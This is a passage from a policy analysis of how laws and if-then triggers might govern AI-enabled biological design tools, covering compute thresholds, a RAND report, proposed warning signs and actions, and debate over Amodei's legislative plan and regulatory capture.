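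| Large company with a smaller model | 5 × 10²⁵ | $2 billion | None for this model | Full systemic-risk duties |
| University with a biological model | 5 × 10²³ | None | None | Probably none, because the model isn't general-purpose |

The last row shows the effect of revoking Executive Order 14110 in the United States. Under the order's interim threshold, a company would have had to report such a biological model. Now neither California's law nor the EU's systemic-risk rules are likely to cover it, even if it is more useful to a trained attacker than any chatbot.

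### Triggers set in advance

Some biosecurity specialists want governments to decide beforehand which findings would lead to which actions. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026), a December report from RAND, applies this "if-then" approach to the biological models that current laws mostly miss. It links particular hazardous abilities to policy responses, including steps to take before a tool reaches the threshold. It also notes that no existing mechanism ties protections to specific advances in these tools.

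RAND's approach goes further than the National Academies' if-then strategy, which concentrates on watching for new datasets. It would also catch a tool that became dangerous through a better design or more computing power, without new data. The preparatory steps and testing before publication are probably the most valuable parts of the approach for tools that universities release openly.

Panjabi's case for triggers comes from experience in the White House. In 2023, officials learned that H5N1 influenza had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. They had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency. Panjabi's team compared records from nearby emergency rooms with those from earlier years, found no unusual rise in cases, and advised against alerting the president. The agreed trigger kept officials from overreacting and would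 have made a real outbreak harder to dismiss.

For AI, Panjabi proposes three warning signs and pairs each with an action.

| Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|
| A person without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need expert judgement | Independent testing of models before deployment |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing tools for biological design systems |
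| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, remote laboratories and makers of benchtop DNA machines |

These signs are better guides to danger than a chatbot's answer to an alarming question, because they concern what people can do with AI's help. The actions can't serve only as responses to the signs, because governments would need to take at least the first two before the signs appeared. A supplier may not be able to recognise an AI-generated sequence unless watermarks or tracing tools already exist, and officials may not learn that a novice has solved an expert's problem unless someone independent is testing for it.

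Any trigger based on a trial also needs a rule for uncertain results. The 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant increase in novices' success rate with AI, but its interval included increases of up to 2.62 times. A rule that adds protections if a trial demonstrates an increase would require no action on these results, while a rule that adds them unless the trial rules out a doubling would require action. The second rule suits an open release, which nobody can reverse, and the first is easier to defend for a hosted model.

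Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, proposes legislation with broader aims, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. That delay addresses AI speeding up its own development and would do little about weapons by itself. The power to block training is more relevant because officials could act before there were any weights to publish or steal. But they would have to judge a model's biology skills before the model existed, which is much harder than testing a finished one.

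Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. Compliance costs can favour large developers. If testing and audits cost each developer a hypothetical $5 million a year, a firm with $50 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on them, while a firm with $50 billion would spend 0.01%. Rules that assume a developer can monitor its users would also favour companies that host their models over those that publish the weights.

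Supporters could reply that legislators can exempt small firms. California puts most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. Such exemptions largely answer the complaint about cost, but they reduce safety somewhat. As training gets cheaper, a small firm may be able to build a model that only a large company could have built a few years earlier, and that model would be just as useful to an attacker.

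A better compromise would be to use a simple, inexpensive test of dangerous abilities to decide which models need closer study, and to have the government pay for the expensive trials when a small developer's model fails. The rules would then favor large companies less, and a dangerous model from a small firm would still get a proper examination. The charge of regulatory capture would still have some merit if large companies wrote the test, which is a good reason for CAISI or another public body to write it.
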